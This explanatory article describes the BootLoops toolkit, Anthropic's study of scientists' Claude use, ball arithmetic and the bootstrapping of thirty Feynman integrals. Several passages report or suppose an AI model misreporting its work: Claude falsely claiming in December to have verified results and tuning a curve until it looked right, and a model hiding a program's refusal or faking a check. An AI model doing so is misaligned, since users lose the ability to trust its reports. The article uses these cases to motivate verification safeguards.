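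The researchers used language-model classifiers instead of reading the conversations themselves. One classifier decided whether a session was scientific research, and a second assigned it to a field and to one of 7,262 research tasks. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that the second classifier chose the right field for 83 percent of 5,000 artificial transcripts with known labels and the right task for 69 percent. Excluding transcripts that still contained the wording of the label lowered the task figure to 64 percent. Results for broad groups of tasks are therefore more reliable than results for any particular task.

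Computer scientists make up 4.3 percent of the world's researchers, but their field accounted for 11.9 percent of sessions in the general interface and 32.7 percent in Claude Code. Mathematics, statistics and the social sciences also had a larger share of general interface sessions than of researchers. Chemistry and medicine had a smaller share, which makes sense for people who spend much of their time in laboratories or with patients.

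The researchers also compared the sessions with estimates of how scientists divide their research time, leaving out teaching and other duties:

| Task | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

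To relate use to capability, the researchers had a language model score how well AI could in theory do each task. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that the top-scoring fifth of tasks made up about twice as large a share of general-interface sessions as of research time, and about four times as large a share of Claude Code sessions. According to 박, scientists hardly used Claude for the lowest-scoring fifth, which includes most physical tasks.

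This pattern supports Schwartz's view that models are much more useful for some tasks than others. It counts against his claim that scientists generally ask for the wrong things, because these scientists already used Claude mostly for what it does well. But the study counted sessions without measuring whether they succeeded, and people who found Claude useless may have stopped using it and dropped out of the sample. The capability scores also came from a language model, which could share other models' misconceptions about what AI does well.

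The study also concerns tasks, whereas Schwartz wants scientists to change which problems they work on. Cleaning a dataset is a suitable task for Claude, but the ecologist who asks for it may have chosen the research question ten years earlier. The session counts don't show whether the ecologist would do better with a different question.

Schwartz's use of Claude in the summer was unusual by these figures, because he asked it to look for research problems. EconoTimes reports that the 528 scientists in a survey accompanying the study ranked ideas and hypotheses as the most important activity for research results, yet few sessions were devoted to them. Some scientists may prefer to do this work themselves, or may ask for ideas in the middle of a session that the classifier labelled as something else. 许 reports that over two thirds of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to generate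 or refine ideas. Both findings can be true, since a scientist can ask for ideas once and then spend many sessions on code.

The researchers also used an economic model to estimate how much AI could speed up research. In their scenarios, the output of statistics and computer science roughly doubles with current capabilities, and grows to 15 or 16 times its present level if AI takes over every step that requires no physical work. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and the researchers do not offer them as forecasts. The doubling is far below the tenfold gain Schwartz reported for his December paper, but he was timing a single calculation after he had chosen the problem.

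## How BootLoops works

In the December calculation, Claude wrote the code, drew the curves and reported whether they agreed, so Schwartz could catch a false result only by reading closely. In BootLoops, a person sets the targets and standards, the model plans the calculation and picks or writes the programs, and the programs do all the computing. The programs are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. Schwartz writes that no result rests on the model's judgment.

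That is a slight overstatement, because the model still turns the question into equations, and a program can evaluate a wrong equation to a hundred digits as easily as a right one. Claude's most serious error in December was a formula it had copied from a different physical system, and exact arithmetic would not have exposed it. The separation does let anyone rerun the programs without the model, and a sceptic can ignore whatever the model wrote about its own reliability.

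### One request from start to finish

Suppose a physicist wants a formula for the "sunrise" integral, which belongs to a diagram where one particle briefly turns into three. With BootLoops, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The model reads the toolkit's instruction files. They cover what each program does, when to use it, what its output means and how to test the answer.
2. It runs a program that identifies the geometry behind the integral. For the sunrise this is an elliptic curve, so logarithms will not be enough.
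3. It runs a reduction, which expresses a whole family of related integrals through a few basic ones.
4. Further programs list the functions the answer could contain and calculate the basic integrals to a great many digits. A fitting program then works out how much of each function the answer needs.
5. If the toolkit lacks some operation, the model writes a program for it and tries it on cases with known answers.
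6. The finished formula has to match independently computed values to at least thirty digits, at points that played no part in deriving it.
7. The new program and its documentation stay in the toolkit for the next problem.

Step 6 would almost certainly reveal a mistake in the middle of this list, because a wrong formula has almost no chance of matching thirty digits by luck. Schwartz acknowledges that the right check depends on the kind of calculation, and Feynman integrals are unusually easy to check. A calculation about a forest may have no independent value to compare with, in which case much more depends on whether the model set up the problem correctly.

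### Nine classes of program

Schwartz sorts the programs into nine classes. The first five are mainly for Feynman integrals, though some of their programs have proved useful elsewhere.

| Class | What the programs do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction engines | Express thousands or even millions of related integrals through a few basic ones | Kira, a public program by Klappert and colleagues |
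| Singularities and geometry | Find every point where an integral can stop varying smoothly, and the geometry that determines which functions its answer needs | SOFIA, by Correia, Giroux and Mizera |
| Differential equations and transport | Find the equation for how an integral changes with masses and energies, and carry a known value along it to other points | Annihilator |
| Evaluators | Calculate an integral's value to hundreds of digits | AMFlow.cpp |
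| Closure and naming | Match a long decimal to a combination of known constants, as 1.644934... matches π²/6 | PSLQ, an algorithm by Ferguson, Bailey and Arno |
| Ball arithmetic | Calculate with numbers that carry proven error bounds | Baller |
| Evidence and statistics | Calculate how probable the data are under a hypothesis | JaCK & Jill, for evolutionary trees |
| Enumeration and audits | List every possible case with a proof that none is missing, or redo a published calculation from its own inputs | Recount |
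| Integrity | Check the output of the other eight classes | A routine in the program Seedling that compares a family of integrals with its diagram before any reduction starts |

Schwartz adopted no public program in four of the classes (differential equations, evidence, enumeration and integrity), so everything in them is new. This matters most for the integrity programs, because AI wrote the code that checks the other AI-written code.

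Schwartz deals with part of this problem by calculating the same thing twice with unrelated software. He kept two public programs for evaluating integrals, pySecDec and FIESTA, because they share no code with the rest of the toolkit. Another program, Leviathan, independently recomputes the points where an integral can become singular. The public programs are probably the better safeguard, because two programs written by the same model can reflect the same misunderstanding even if they share no code, much as Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed the same terms in December.

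### How a program enters the toolkit

Most of the programs are new, including about a hundred for Feynman integrals. Many of the others come from physicists who published their code, and the toolkit would have been much harder to build without their work. Schwartz describes four ways a program can enter the toolkit.

The BootLoops version of SOFIA is a port of a package written for Mathematica, a commercial program. Such a package contains original physics but relies on Mathematica for routine jobs such as linear algebra and high-precision arithmetic. Claude wrote replacements for those routine jobs from standard published algorithms, then translated the package to use them. Schwartz says nobody tried to reverse-engineer Mathematica itself. Users of the port need no Mathematica licence, and a model can read and change every layer of the program. BootLoops also includes a port of Blade, a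 reduction program by Guan, Liu, Ma and Wu, made in the same way.

AMFlow.cpp is an upgrade of an existing program. It uses auxiliary-mass flow, a method devised by Xiao Liu and Yan-Qing Ma of the Peking University group that also produced Blade. The method adds an artificial mass to the particles in the diagram. The integral is easy to calculate when this mass is very large, and a differential equation then gives its value at zero mass, which is the value physicists want. Other programmers had already rewritten Liu and Ma's package in C++, and Schwartz adopted that version as a fork, a full copy of a project that carries its own changes. The C++ version had trouble distinguishing nearly identical families of solutions at very high precision, so Claude rebuilt the part that solves the equations. The fork keeps the original code, licence and credits intact, and Schwartz can offer the changes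 back to the original project.

The program Eichler implements methods that had existed only on paper. Claude first wrote it for one function, then extended it to a family of elliptic curves and later to more complicated surfaces. The program is named after the mathematician Martin Eichler, who in 1957 studied a type of integral that now appears in elliptic Feynman integrals. Many other published methods have never been released as code, and implementing them seems a particularly good use of a model that reads quickly and codes well.

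Landau Alphabet is an example of a program built from scratch. SOFIA and similar programs find where an integral can be singular, but Schwartz found no public program that turned those locations into the list of ingredients for a possible answer. Claude wrote Landau Alphabet and a companion program, Ansatzer, for this step.

The programs have often proved useful for problems very different from the ones they were written for. Claude wrote Annihilator to find the differential equations of certain Feynman integrals, and Schwartz and his collaborators later used it unchanged on evolutionary trees. This reuse supports his claim about carrying methods between fields better than a long list of programs would, since the two problems evidently share enough mathematics for the same code to work.

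### Ball arithmetic

A ball is a number together with a margin of error. It consists of a midpoint $m$ and a radius $r$, and stands for every number from $m-r$ to $m+r$. All of ball arithmetic follows from one rule, the containment rule. If $\circ$ is addition, multiplication or another operation, then

$$x \in [m_1 \pm r_1],\quad y \in [m_2 \pm r_2] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x \circ y \in [m_1 \pm r_1] \circ [m_2 \pm r_2].$$

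Whichever number you choose from each ball, the exact result lies in the ball that the computer returns. For multiplication, a radius of $|m_1|r_2 + |m_2|r_1 + r_1r_2$ is large enough. For example, 2 ± 0.1 times 3 ± 0.1 gives 6 ± 0.51, which contains both the smallest possible product, 1.9 × 2.9 = 5.51, and the largest, 2.1 × 3.1 = 6.51. The computer also enlarges the radius slightly whenever it rounds. Because every step keeps the true value inside the ball, the final ball contains it too, even after a million steps.

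When the computer divides by a ball that contains zero, such as 0.1 ± 0.2, it has to return an infinite radius, because dividing by numbers close to zero can give results of any size. None of the result's digits are then guaranteed.

Without ball arithmetic, a programmer who wants a guarantee has to work out by hand how the errors build up. The *Feature overview* in the documentation for FLINT, a free mathematical library, describes this as slow and prone to mistakes, and says ball arithmetic makes it effectively automatic. Ball arithmetic is also faster than the older interval arithmetic because it needs full precision only for the ball's midpoint. Interval arithmetic stores both ends of the range at full precision, so it takes about twice as long as ordinary arithmetic.

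Muller's recurrence shows how the bounds behave. An ordinary program's results approach 100, although the true hundredth term is about 6.0000000161. In the form Schwartz uses, each new term is 111, minus 1130 divided by the latest term, plus 3000 divided by the product of the latest two terms. The starting values, 2 and −4, and the next term, 18.5, are exact, so their radius is zero. To compute the term after that, the computer has to divide 1130 by 18.5, which gives an endless string of digits, and the radius becomes very slightly larger than zero.

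With fifty digits of working precision, the ball for $x_{30}$ is 6.0056486887714211 ± 0.000003. It contains the true value, which is 6.0056486887714203 to 16 decimal places, but the actual error is less than a billionth of the radius. By $x_{34}$ the radius has grown to more than 6, so the ball contains zero. The recurrence then divides by that ball, and every later radius is infinite. With 300 digits, the radius at $x_{30}$ is about $2\times10^{-256}$, and the calculation reaches $x_{100}$ with all its printed digits guaranteed.

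Baller uses Arb, a public library by Fredrik Johansson that is more than a decade older than BootLoops. If Baller cannot guarantee the number of digits the user asked for, it returns a refusal that names the failed test. Checking an answer by rerunning an ordinary program with more digits can miss an error. For example, Muller's recurrence wrongly gives 100 with both sixteen and fifty digits.

Two numbers must differ if their balls do not overlap. Overlapping balls do not prove that the numbers are equal, because they always leave room for a tiny difference. For equalities, Schwartz relies on exact fractions, algebraic proofs or, for formulas such as those for Feynman integrals, agreement to many digits.

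Balls can also prove that a system of equations has a solution. The Krawczyk test, from 1969, can prove that a given range of values contains exactly one solution, and Schwartz uses it on a simple model of oxygen in the atmosphere. Someone first has to supply a matrix that puts the equations in a convenient form. The test may fail if the matrix is badly chosen, but if it passes, the conclusion holds whatever the matrix was. This suits a language model well, because its bad guesses waste computing time but don't produce false results.

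### When the bounds become uselessly wide

The radius at $x_{30}$ was far too large because simple ball arithmetic does not track how quantities depend on each other. Near 6, a small error $e$ in $x_n$ changes the term with 1130 by about $31.4e$ and the term with 3000 by about $13.9e$ in the opposite direction. The changes partly cancel, leaving $17.5e$. Ball arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated and adds the sizes of their changes to cover the worst case, which gives $45.3e$. With the small contribution from $x_{n-1}$, the bound grows about 46-fold at each step, while the actual error grows about 17-fold.

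Rewriting the formula to factor out $1/x_n$ slows the bound's growth to about eighteenfold per step. But most formulas have no similarly helpful rearrangement, and finding the tightest possible bound is usually intractable.

In statistics the problem can be much worse. A likelihood, the probability of the observed data for a given value of some unknown rate, is often a product of hundreds of factors that all depend on that rate. According to Schwartz, the bounds in one such calculation had a width of $10^{22}$, although the likelihood's true sensitivity to the rate was only a few hundred. The bounds were correct but too wide to be useful.

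Simple ball arithmetic can produce error bounds that are far too wide. For example, the product of a hundred copies of $(1+x)(1-x)$, with $x$ between −0.1 and 0.1, lies between 0.37 and 1, because $1-x$ is small whenever $1+x$ is large. Simple ball arithmetic ignores this relationship and replaces each of the 200 factors with 1 ± 0.1, which gives a final ball of about 1 ± 190 million.

The repair is to keep $x$ as a symbol while multiplying, and to insert its range only at the end:

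$$\bigl[(1+x)(1-x)\bigr]^{100} = (1-x^2)^{100} = 1 - 100x^2 + R, \qquad 0 \le R \le 4950x^4.$$

The linear terms in $x$ cancel before they can widen the bounds. For $x$ between −0.1 and 0.1, $1-100x^2$ lies between 0 and 1, and the remainder $R$ is at most 0.495, so the product lies between 0 and 1.495. This range is still wider than the true one, but it is usable. Keeping more terms would narrow it further.

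Mathematicians call this classical device a centred Taylor form. BootLoops implements it in a routine called ERAS, short for "exact remainder-aware series". Claude wrote ERAS when the problem first came up, in a calculation on linguistic data, and Schwartz has since used it for mixture models and population genetics. The routine comes with a set of problems with known answers, which anyone who adapts it has to reproduce. A statistician would probably have known of the device or found it in a textbook. The next user doesn't have to recognise the problem from scratch, because the routine is already in the toolkit.

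### The working rules

BootLoops also includes written rules for scientific practice. One is to test a method on problems with planted answers before using it on real data. Another is to record the source and precision of every reference value, so that nobody mistakes a number with twelve reliable digits for one with fifty. The instruction files also encourage the model to extend an existing program where possible before writing another, because the toolkit would otherwise soon fill with near-duplicates, each with its own bugs.

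Schwartz's written instructions in December did not stop Claude from falsely claiming to have verified its work, which is some reason to doubt that such rules achieve much. The rules in BootLoops are more specific, which may help, but a model can still ignore them.

Rules that a program enforces are more reliable. For example, Baller returns a refusal instead of a number if it cannot guarantee sixteen digits. The model could still leave the refusal out of its summary, so a careful user should check Baller's output, or at least rerun the last step, before relying on the result.

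### Other models, Claude Science and Codex

Because BootLoops is made of ordinary programs and text files, Schwartz expects any model that can work as an agent, including future ones, to be able to use and extend it. This is sensible, given how quickly models go out of date. But Claude ran all the calculations in his paper, so the paper doesn't show how well another company's model would do. A program gives the same output for the same input whichever model runs it, but a weaker model might choose the wrong program or give it the wrong equation.

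Claude Science is a desktop application for researchers that Anthropic released on 30 June 2026. *Test Driving Claude Science* (2026), a University of Virginia scientist's account of trying it that day, notes Anthropic's claim that the application can trace every step from raw data to finished figure. The scientist gave it a literature review and a data project that had been waiting for more than a year. Claude Science worked alone for a couple of hours and did not complete everything on the first attempt, but the scientist still thought it a major advance over earlier ways of working.

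Schwartz sees a resemblance because both products make powerful software usable for people who have not mastered it, but they offer different assurances. A record of every step lets a reader trace where a figure came from, though the figure can still rest on a badly rounded number. BootLoops can guarantee the digits of that number, but not how someone collected or cleaned the data.

Codex is more general than BootLoops or Claude Science, since OpenAI built it for programming of all kinds. Users can run BootLoops inside Codex or Claude Science. The main practical difference is that BootLoops is open source, so a biologist can add a missing function, or have a model add it, without waiting for a company to do so.

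Every program has a documentation page on the project's website, and Schwartz hopes that scientists who use the toolkit will extend it. All the growth he describes in the paper happened within his own project before the release, so it doesn't show whether outsiders will extend the toolkit too. New programs from outsiders would be the best evidence that the toolkit is useful, and bug reports from them would be almost as valuable.

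### What the design leaves to people

The answer is exact or has a proven bound if the programs are correct and the equations are the right ones, but either condition can fail.

Bugs are the more obvious danger. Schwartz points out that a program can silently skip part of a search and then report that the search was complete. Similarly, a ball arithmetic program that made the radius slightly too small at each step would return invalid guarantees that looked the same as valid ones. Arb is a reassuring foundation because it is public and much older than BootLoops. The newer programs have been used for only a few months, mostly by the project that produced them, so a comparison with unrelated software is better evidence that they work than any assurance from the model that wrote them.

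Wrong equations and assumptions are harder to guard against, because the programs work just as well with them. In Muller's recurrence, for example, Baller's certified value, very close to 6, is right if the sequence starts from exactly 2 and −4. But if −4 was a measurement and the true value was −4.000001, the exact sequence tends to 100. The ordinary program's wrong answer would then be very nearly right about the real system, and the certified answer would be badly wrong. To avoid this, a user has to know that −4 was a measurement and how accurate it was, and enter it as a ball with a realistic radius. Baller would then be unable to certify an answer.

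Schwartz writes that the model makes these tools easy to use even for someone who doesn't fully understand how they work. In March, he had found Claude sloppy enough that he considered expertise in the field essential for judging its accuracy. Both can be true if the user understands the scientific question and relies on the toolkit only for technique. An ecologist can use ball arithmetic without knowing how Arb rounds a number. A physicist who applies the same program to an ecologist's data takes more risk, because he may not know enough ecology to judge the result.

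## Thirty Feynman integrals: calculations that can be checked digit by digit

Schwartz took less of a risk when he used BootLoops in his own field, where he and Claude found explicit formulas for thirty Feynman integrals. Such formulas are hard to produce but easy to check.

### What a Feynman integral is for

To predict how often a collision has a given outcome, physicists draw a diagram of each way that outcome could happen. Each diagram stands for a mathematical expression, and the expressions add up to a complex number called the amplitude. The square of the amplitude's size gives the probability of the outcome.

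In the simplest diagrams, conservation of momentum fixes the momentum of every particle. In a diagram with a closed loop, any amount of momentum can circulate around the loop, so physicists have to integrate over all possible amounts. With $L$ loops and $N$ internal lines, and leaving out constant factors, the integral is

$$I = \int \frac{d^dk_1\, d^dk_2 \cdots d^dk_L}{D_1 D_2 \cdots D_N}, \qquad D_j = q_j^2 - m_j^2.$$

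Each $k$ is the momentum running around one loop, and each $D_j$ belongs to one internal line, whose particle has mass $m_j$ and momentum $q_j$. In ordinary spacetime $d = 4$, so a two-loop integral is eight-dimensional.

The bubble is one of the easiest cases. A particle splits into two, which then recombine. In a toy world with one dimension of space and one of time, and with particles of mass 1, a standard change of variables turns the bubble into

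$$B(s) = \int_0^1 \frac{dx}{1 + x(1-x)s} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{s(s+4)}}\,\ln\frac{\beta+1}{\beta-1}, \qquad \beta = \sqrt{1+\frac{4}{s}}.$$

Here $s$ is the square of the momentum passing through the diagram, with its sign chosen so that the integral has no singularities for positive $s$. At $s = 4/3$, for example, the formula gives ¾ ln 3, or about 0.824.

Few integrals are this simple. Each loop adds more integrations, and each new mass or momentum adds a variable to the answer. Physicists can usually still calculate the value at any one point as precisely as they want, but a formula is useful because it is fast to evaluate at many energies and angles and shows how the integral behaves in extreme conditions.

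### The functions in the answers

The logarithm in the bubble is the simplest of the polylogarithms, which have the series

$$\mathrm{Li}_n(z) = z + \frac{z^2}{2^n} + \frac{z^3}{3^n} + \dots$$

With $n = 1$ this is $-\ln(1-z)$, and with $n = 2$ it is called the dilogarithm. One-loop integrals need only functions from this family, according to *Bounded Collection of Feynman Integral Calabi-Yau Geometries* (2019). Wilhelm's talk *A Bestiary of Feynman Integral Calabi-Yau Geometries in WP1,...,1,n* includes examples that give a logarithm in two dimensions and a dilogarithm in four. Physicists can break polylogarithms into simpler parts, and they can sometimes guess an answer well enough to skip the integral, as von Hippel explains in *Cabinet of Curiosities* (2022).

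Harder functions come from square roots. The integral of $1/\sqrt{1-x^2}$ is just an inverse sine, but a second factor under the root gives an elliptic integral,

$$K(z) = \int_0^1 \frac{dx}{\sqrt{(1-x^2)(1-zx^2)}},$$

which no combination of polylogarithms can replace. The reason is geometrical. Call the square root $y$, and let $x$ and $y$ be complex numbers. The solutions of $y^2 = 1-x^2$ then form a sphere, while those of $y^2 = (1-x^2)(1-zx^2)$ form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Mathematicians call this torus an elliptic curve. There are two independent ways to travel around it, and each has its own integral, called a period. One is proportional to $K(z)$ and the other to $K(1-z)$.

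A torus has one complex dimension, its counterpart the K3 surface has two, and a Calabi–Yau threefold has three. String theorists studied Calabi–Yau shapes as a way to curl up their theory's extra dimensions. The sunrise diagram, in which three lines join the same two points, leads to an elliptic curve. Adding a fourth line gives the three-loop "banana", which leads to a K3 surface, and adding a fifth gives the four-loop banana, which leads to a threefold. The answers contain periods of these shapes, which are integrals over closed surfaces inside them.

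This sequence has no obvious end. Von Hippel (2018), in *Calabi-Yaus for Higgs Phenomenology*, describes a different family of diagrams, the traintracks, that is elliptic at two loops and needs a K3 surface at three. For one class of massless integrals, *Bounded Collection* proves that the dimension of the shape cannot exceed $2(L-1)$ at $L$ loops and gives examples that reach this limit at every $L$, so nobody can draw up a final list of functions.

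### Guessing the answer and ruling out the rest

Physicists have long wanted to avoid direct integration. In the 1950s and 60s, Geoffrey Chew and others tried to determine amplitudes from general principles alone, an approach Chew called the bootstrap. The less ambitious modern version starts from a guess and narrows it down. In *Bootstrapping in the Real World*, von Hippel describes a problem in quantum chromodynamics where the guess had thirteen unknown parameters. His own guess, in a simpler theory, had over a thousand. *The Disordered Universe 2025* (2026) lists the usual ingredients as the types of function, the symmetries of the problem and separate calculations of limiting cases.

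Schwartz works on one integral at a time instead of a whole amplitude, and combines two methods he helped develop. The first is the Landau bootstrap, which uses singular points. He published on it in 2024 with Holmfridur Hannesdottir, Andrew McLeod and Cristian Vergu. *Analytic Regression of Feynman Integrals from High-Precision Numerical Sampling* (Barrera, Dersy and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, a numerical method.

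The bubble is small enough to show how the two approaches work together:

1. *Find where the integral can be singular.* As $s$ becomes negative, the denominator $1 + x(1-x)s$ first reaches zero at $s = -4$, when $x$ is ½. With this choice of sign, $s = -4$ corresponds to an energy of 2, just enough to create two real particles of mass 1. The other candidates are $s = 0$ and infinite $s$. These places determine the expressions that may appear inside the logarithms, known as letters. Here they are $s$, $s+4$ and $(\beta+1)/(\beta-1)$.
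2. *Classify the geometry.* Physicists use the maximal cut, which is what remains of the integral when every internal particle has to behave like a real one. For the bubble it is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(s+4)}$. There is no torus, so polylogarithms are enough.
3. *Write the most general answer.* The cut supplies the factor in front, and each letter gets an unknown coefficient:

$$B(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{s(s+4)}}\left[c_1 \ln\frac{\beta+1}{\beta-1} + c_2\ln s + c_3 \ln(s+4)\right].$$

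4. *Apply exact constraints.* The original integral contains no square root, so the answer cannot depend on which sign the root has. Flipping the sign reverses the factor in front, and the bracket must reverse too. The first logarithm does, since $\beta$ becomes $-\beta$. The other two do not change, so $c_2$ and $c_3$ are zero.
5. *Fix what is left with precise numbers.* At $s = 4/3$, numerical integration gives 0.8239592165. The factor in front is 3/8 and the logarithm is ln 3, so $c_1$ has to be 2.0000000000.

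The formula then predicts 0.9241962407 at $s = 1/2$, a point not used to find it, and numerical integration gives the same ten digits. The last step in finding the formula was unnecessary, because $B(0) = 1$ and the formula approaches $c_1/2$ as $s$ goes to zero, so $c_1$ is exactly 2. Schwartz finds that exact constraints often determine the polylogarithmic integrals completely. For harder integrals, they typically leave between a hundred and a thousand unknown coefficients.

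Schwartz's belief that nobody had previously obtained an elliptic integral purely by the bootstrap needs some qualification. *Bootstrapping elliptic Feynman integrals using Schubert analysis* (Morales, Spiering and colleagues, 2022) had already presented a bootstrap of the symbol of a two-loop elliptic integral. A symbol records which letters a function contains and in what order, but drops some of the constants. Schwartz can probably still claim to be the first to bootstrap the full function for such an integral, though the idea of bootstrapping an elliptic integral was about four years old.

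### Turning decimals into exact coefficients

The bubble had only one unknown left, so a division was enough to find it. With several unknowns, BootLoops uses integer-relation fitting. Given numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to many digits, the algorithms PSLQ and LLL look for integers, not all zero, such that

$$a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots + a_nx_n = 0.$$

A conference talk by the physicist Florian Loebbert contains a good small example. An integral $\phi(z)$ satisfies an equation whose two independent solutions are $K(z)$ and $K(1-z)$, so it has to be some fixed amount of one plus some fixed amount of the other. At $z = 0.2$ the three numbers are

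$$\phi = 15.6673157017, \qquad K(0.2) = 1.6596235986, \qquad K(0.8) = 2.2572053268.$$

The integers 1, −4 and −4 make the sum zero to within rounding. The formula is therefore $\phi(z) = 4K(z) + 4K(1-z)$, which is Loebbert's result.

Testing every combination of integers would take far too long for a large problem. Euclid's method of repeatedly subtracting the smaller number from the larger quickly finds a relation between two numbers, and PSLQ and LLL do something similar for many numbers.

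With too few digits, integers can appear to relate almost any numbers. For example, $34K(0.2)$ and $25K(0.8)$ both round to 56.43, so someone with only two decimals might think they are equal. To four decimals, they are 56.4272 and 56.4301. As a rough rule, $n$ numbers known to $D$ digits always have a false relation with integers of size about $10^{D/(n-1)}$. For three numbers and ten digits, that is about 100,000, so a relation with integers no larger than 4 is very unlikely to be an accident. Finding a hundred three-digit coefficients from a single value would take about 300 digits, which is why BootLoops needs such precise samples.

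Schwartz accepts a relation only if its integers are far below that limit and it still holds when the working precision changes. The program must also recover a planted control, a made-up relation he already knows is there. If the search fails, the algorithm can rule out any relation with integers below a stated size. The constant then goes into the formula as a written-out integral, because some constants from elliptic curves probably have no simpler name.

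### When no fit can work

Some integrals need a different method, which starts from a differential equation. The bubble obeys

$$s(s+4)\,\frac{dB}{ds} + (s+2)\,B = 2,$$

and together with $B(0) = 1$ this determines its value for every positive $s$. No guess about the form of the answer is necessary. For a real diagram, the reduction programs produce a system of such equations, one for each basic integral, and other programs solve it from a point where the values are exactly known.

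Elliptic integrals are the main reason for keeping this second route. A torus has two periods, but the maximal cut gives only the first. If the true answer were $K(z) + zK(1-z)$, a fit at $z = 0.2$ would give the second period a coefficient of 0.2, and a fit at $z = 0.3$ would give it 0.3. No constant coefficient works at both points, at any precision. Schwartz checks for this mixing before sampling and uses the differential equations for the affected integrals. He obtained six of the thirty formulas this way and the other 24 by the bootstrap.

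### A match to thirty digits

Whichever route a formula $F$ comes from, Schwartz accepts it only if it agrees with a separately calculated value of the integral:

$$\frac{|F(s_k) - I^{\text{num}}(s_k)|}{|I^{\text{num}}(s_k)|} < 10^{-30} \quad\text{for every test point } s_k.$$

A formula must be tested at points that were not used to derive it. Schwartz puts the probability that a wrong formula would match by chance at around $10^{-30}$, so even a search through a billion of them would be very unlikely to find one that passed.

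The test is one part of what he calls the BootLoops standard. A finished integral must have:

- an explicit formula built from a declared list of letters, in which every constant is either a classical one or a written-out convergent integral
- a program that evaluates the formula by itself, at any point and to any precision
- agreement with the independent values to at least thirty digits, at two different working precisions

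This leaves a model much less room to cheat than Claude had in December, when it could adjust a curve until it looked right. A smooth curve through the sampled values would not pass, because it is not an explicit formula and would fail at new points. A numerical integration program disguised as a formula would not pass either, because the evaluator has to work without numerical integration. A model could still lie about having run the test, or compare the formula with itself, but a sceptic can catch either by choosing a new point and running the comparison again.

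The two sides of the comparison are not always fully independent. In most cases, auxiliary-mass flow calculates both the samples for the fit and the values for the test, though each calculation starts from a separate reduction. Claude also rebuilt part of that program. A bug would probably be caught, because wrong values would rarely follow an exact formula at points outside the fit. A mistake in the setup, such as a wrong mass or a missing factor of two, could more easily go unnoticed because it would affect both sides equally. BootLoops therefore checks each family of integrals against its diagram, and comparison with other people's published formulas is an even better safeguard.

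Even a perfect match isn't a proof, as Schwartz acknowledges. Two numbers can agree for hundreds of digits and still be different. For example, the sum

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{\lfloor n\tanh\pi\rfloor}{10^n}$$

agrees with 1/81 to 268 decimal places, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The two differ after that, because tanh π is about 0.9963 and the rounding changes at $n = 269$. This is a deliberate trick with a single number, and a formula that passes at several unrelated points is much safer. For collider physics the distinction hardly matters, since no experiment measures anything close to thirty digits. A mathematician who wanted to build on one of the formulas would still have to prove it.

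### The thirty integrals

The integrals have between one and four loops. Most of them are elliptic:

| Geometry | Integrals | Example | Fewest digits in an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere (polylogarithms) | 8 | Three-loop ladder | 66 |
| Elliptic curve | 17 | Equal-mass sunrise | 37 |
| K3 surface | 2 | Three-loop banana | 47 |
| Calabi–Yau threefold | 2 | Four-loop banana | 45 |
| Sphere, with a K3 surface in a simpler part of the diagram | 1 | Crossed light-by-light box | 33 |

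Many results far exceed these minimums, and most of the elliptic ones reach 100 digits or more. The crossed box is unusual because its most complicated part looks polylogarithmic, but Schwartz showed that no polylogarithmic formula over its own letters exists.

Other researchers had already calculated fifteen of the thirty. Schwartz used their formulas only for a final comparison, and all fifteen agree. This is good evidence that the programs work, because those researchers were not involved in BootLoops. It is weaker evidence that Claude could have found the answers unaided, since the papers may well have been in its training data.

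Schwartz found no earlier calculation of the other fifteen. They are a fairer test of the method, but their novelty is less certain than their correctness because a literature search can miss earlier work. The list is numbered up to 35 with five gaps, so a few candidates may have been dropped. A formula that passes the digit-by-digit check is equally good however many others failed, though such omissions would be a concern for most kinds of evidence.

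### A known integral and a new one

The equal-mass sunrise is one of the fifteen known cases. A particle turns into three particles of mass 1, which then recombine. In two dimensions, with $t$ for the square of the energy, the integral is

$$S(t) = \int_0^\infty\!\!\int_0^\infty \frac{dx\,dy}{(1+x+y)(x+y+xy) - t\,xy}.$$

The denominator is a cubic polynomial in $x$ and $y$, and the points where it vanishes form a torus. Its differential equation is

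$$\frac{d}{dt}\left[t(t-1)(t-9)\frac{dS}{dt}\right] + (t-3)\,S = -6.$$

The singular points can be read from the first term, at $t = 0$, 1 and 9. At $t = 9$ the energy is 3, just enough to make three real particles of mass 1. Without the −6, the equation has two independent solutions, the two periods of the torus. The integral itself starts from a value that is known exactly,

$$S(0) = 3\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{4^2} - \frac{1}{5^2} + \frac{1}{7^2} - \frac{1}{8^2} + \dots\right) \approx 2.3439.$$

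The torus changes shape as $t$ changes. When the masses are equal, the shape changes in a very symmetrical pattern, and the answer can be written using modular forms, which are functions from number theory with a matching symmetry. The BootLoops formula agrees with the numerical values to at least 140 digits and with the published result.

The unequal-mass kite is one of the new integrals. A kite is a sunrise with an extra massless line across it, and it has the same torus. When the masses differ, the torus no longer follows the symmetrical pattern, so the modular forms that solve the equal-mass case can't be used. Schwartz had the programs solve the differential equations instead, starting from zero momentum. The result agrees with independent values to at least 125 digits. Nobody had published a formula to compare it with, so this numerical agreement is the only evidence that the result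 is correct. I would be surprised if it were wrong, but a second group could settle the question quickly with its own software.

The number of matching digits doesn't measure how useful a formula is. Some of the thirty integrals belong to processes that physicists study at colliders, such as the production of a Higgs boson or a pair of W bosons. Others are closer to exercises, such as a kite whose squared masses are 1, 4, 9, 2 and 0. Even the W boson calculation, with its 76 basic integrals, covers only one line through the possible energies and angles. To predict what a detector will record, physicists need the full range of energies and angles and all the other diagrams.

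### Claude's nine-loop amplitude

A week before Schwartz released BootLoops, Anthropic announced the much larger bootstrap calculation that answered von Hippel's challenge. Claude had worked out the nine-loop amplitude for six particles in planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a simplified relative of the theories that describe real forces. Physicists use this theory to try out new methods.

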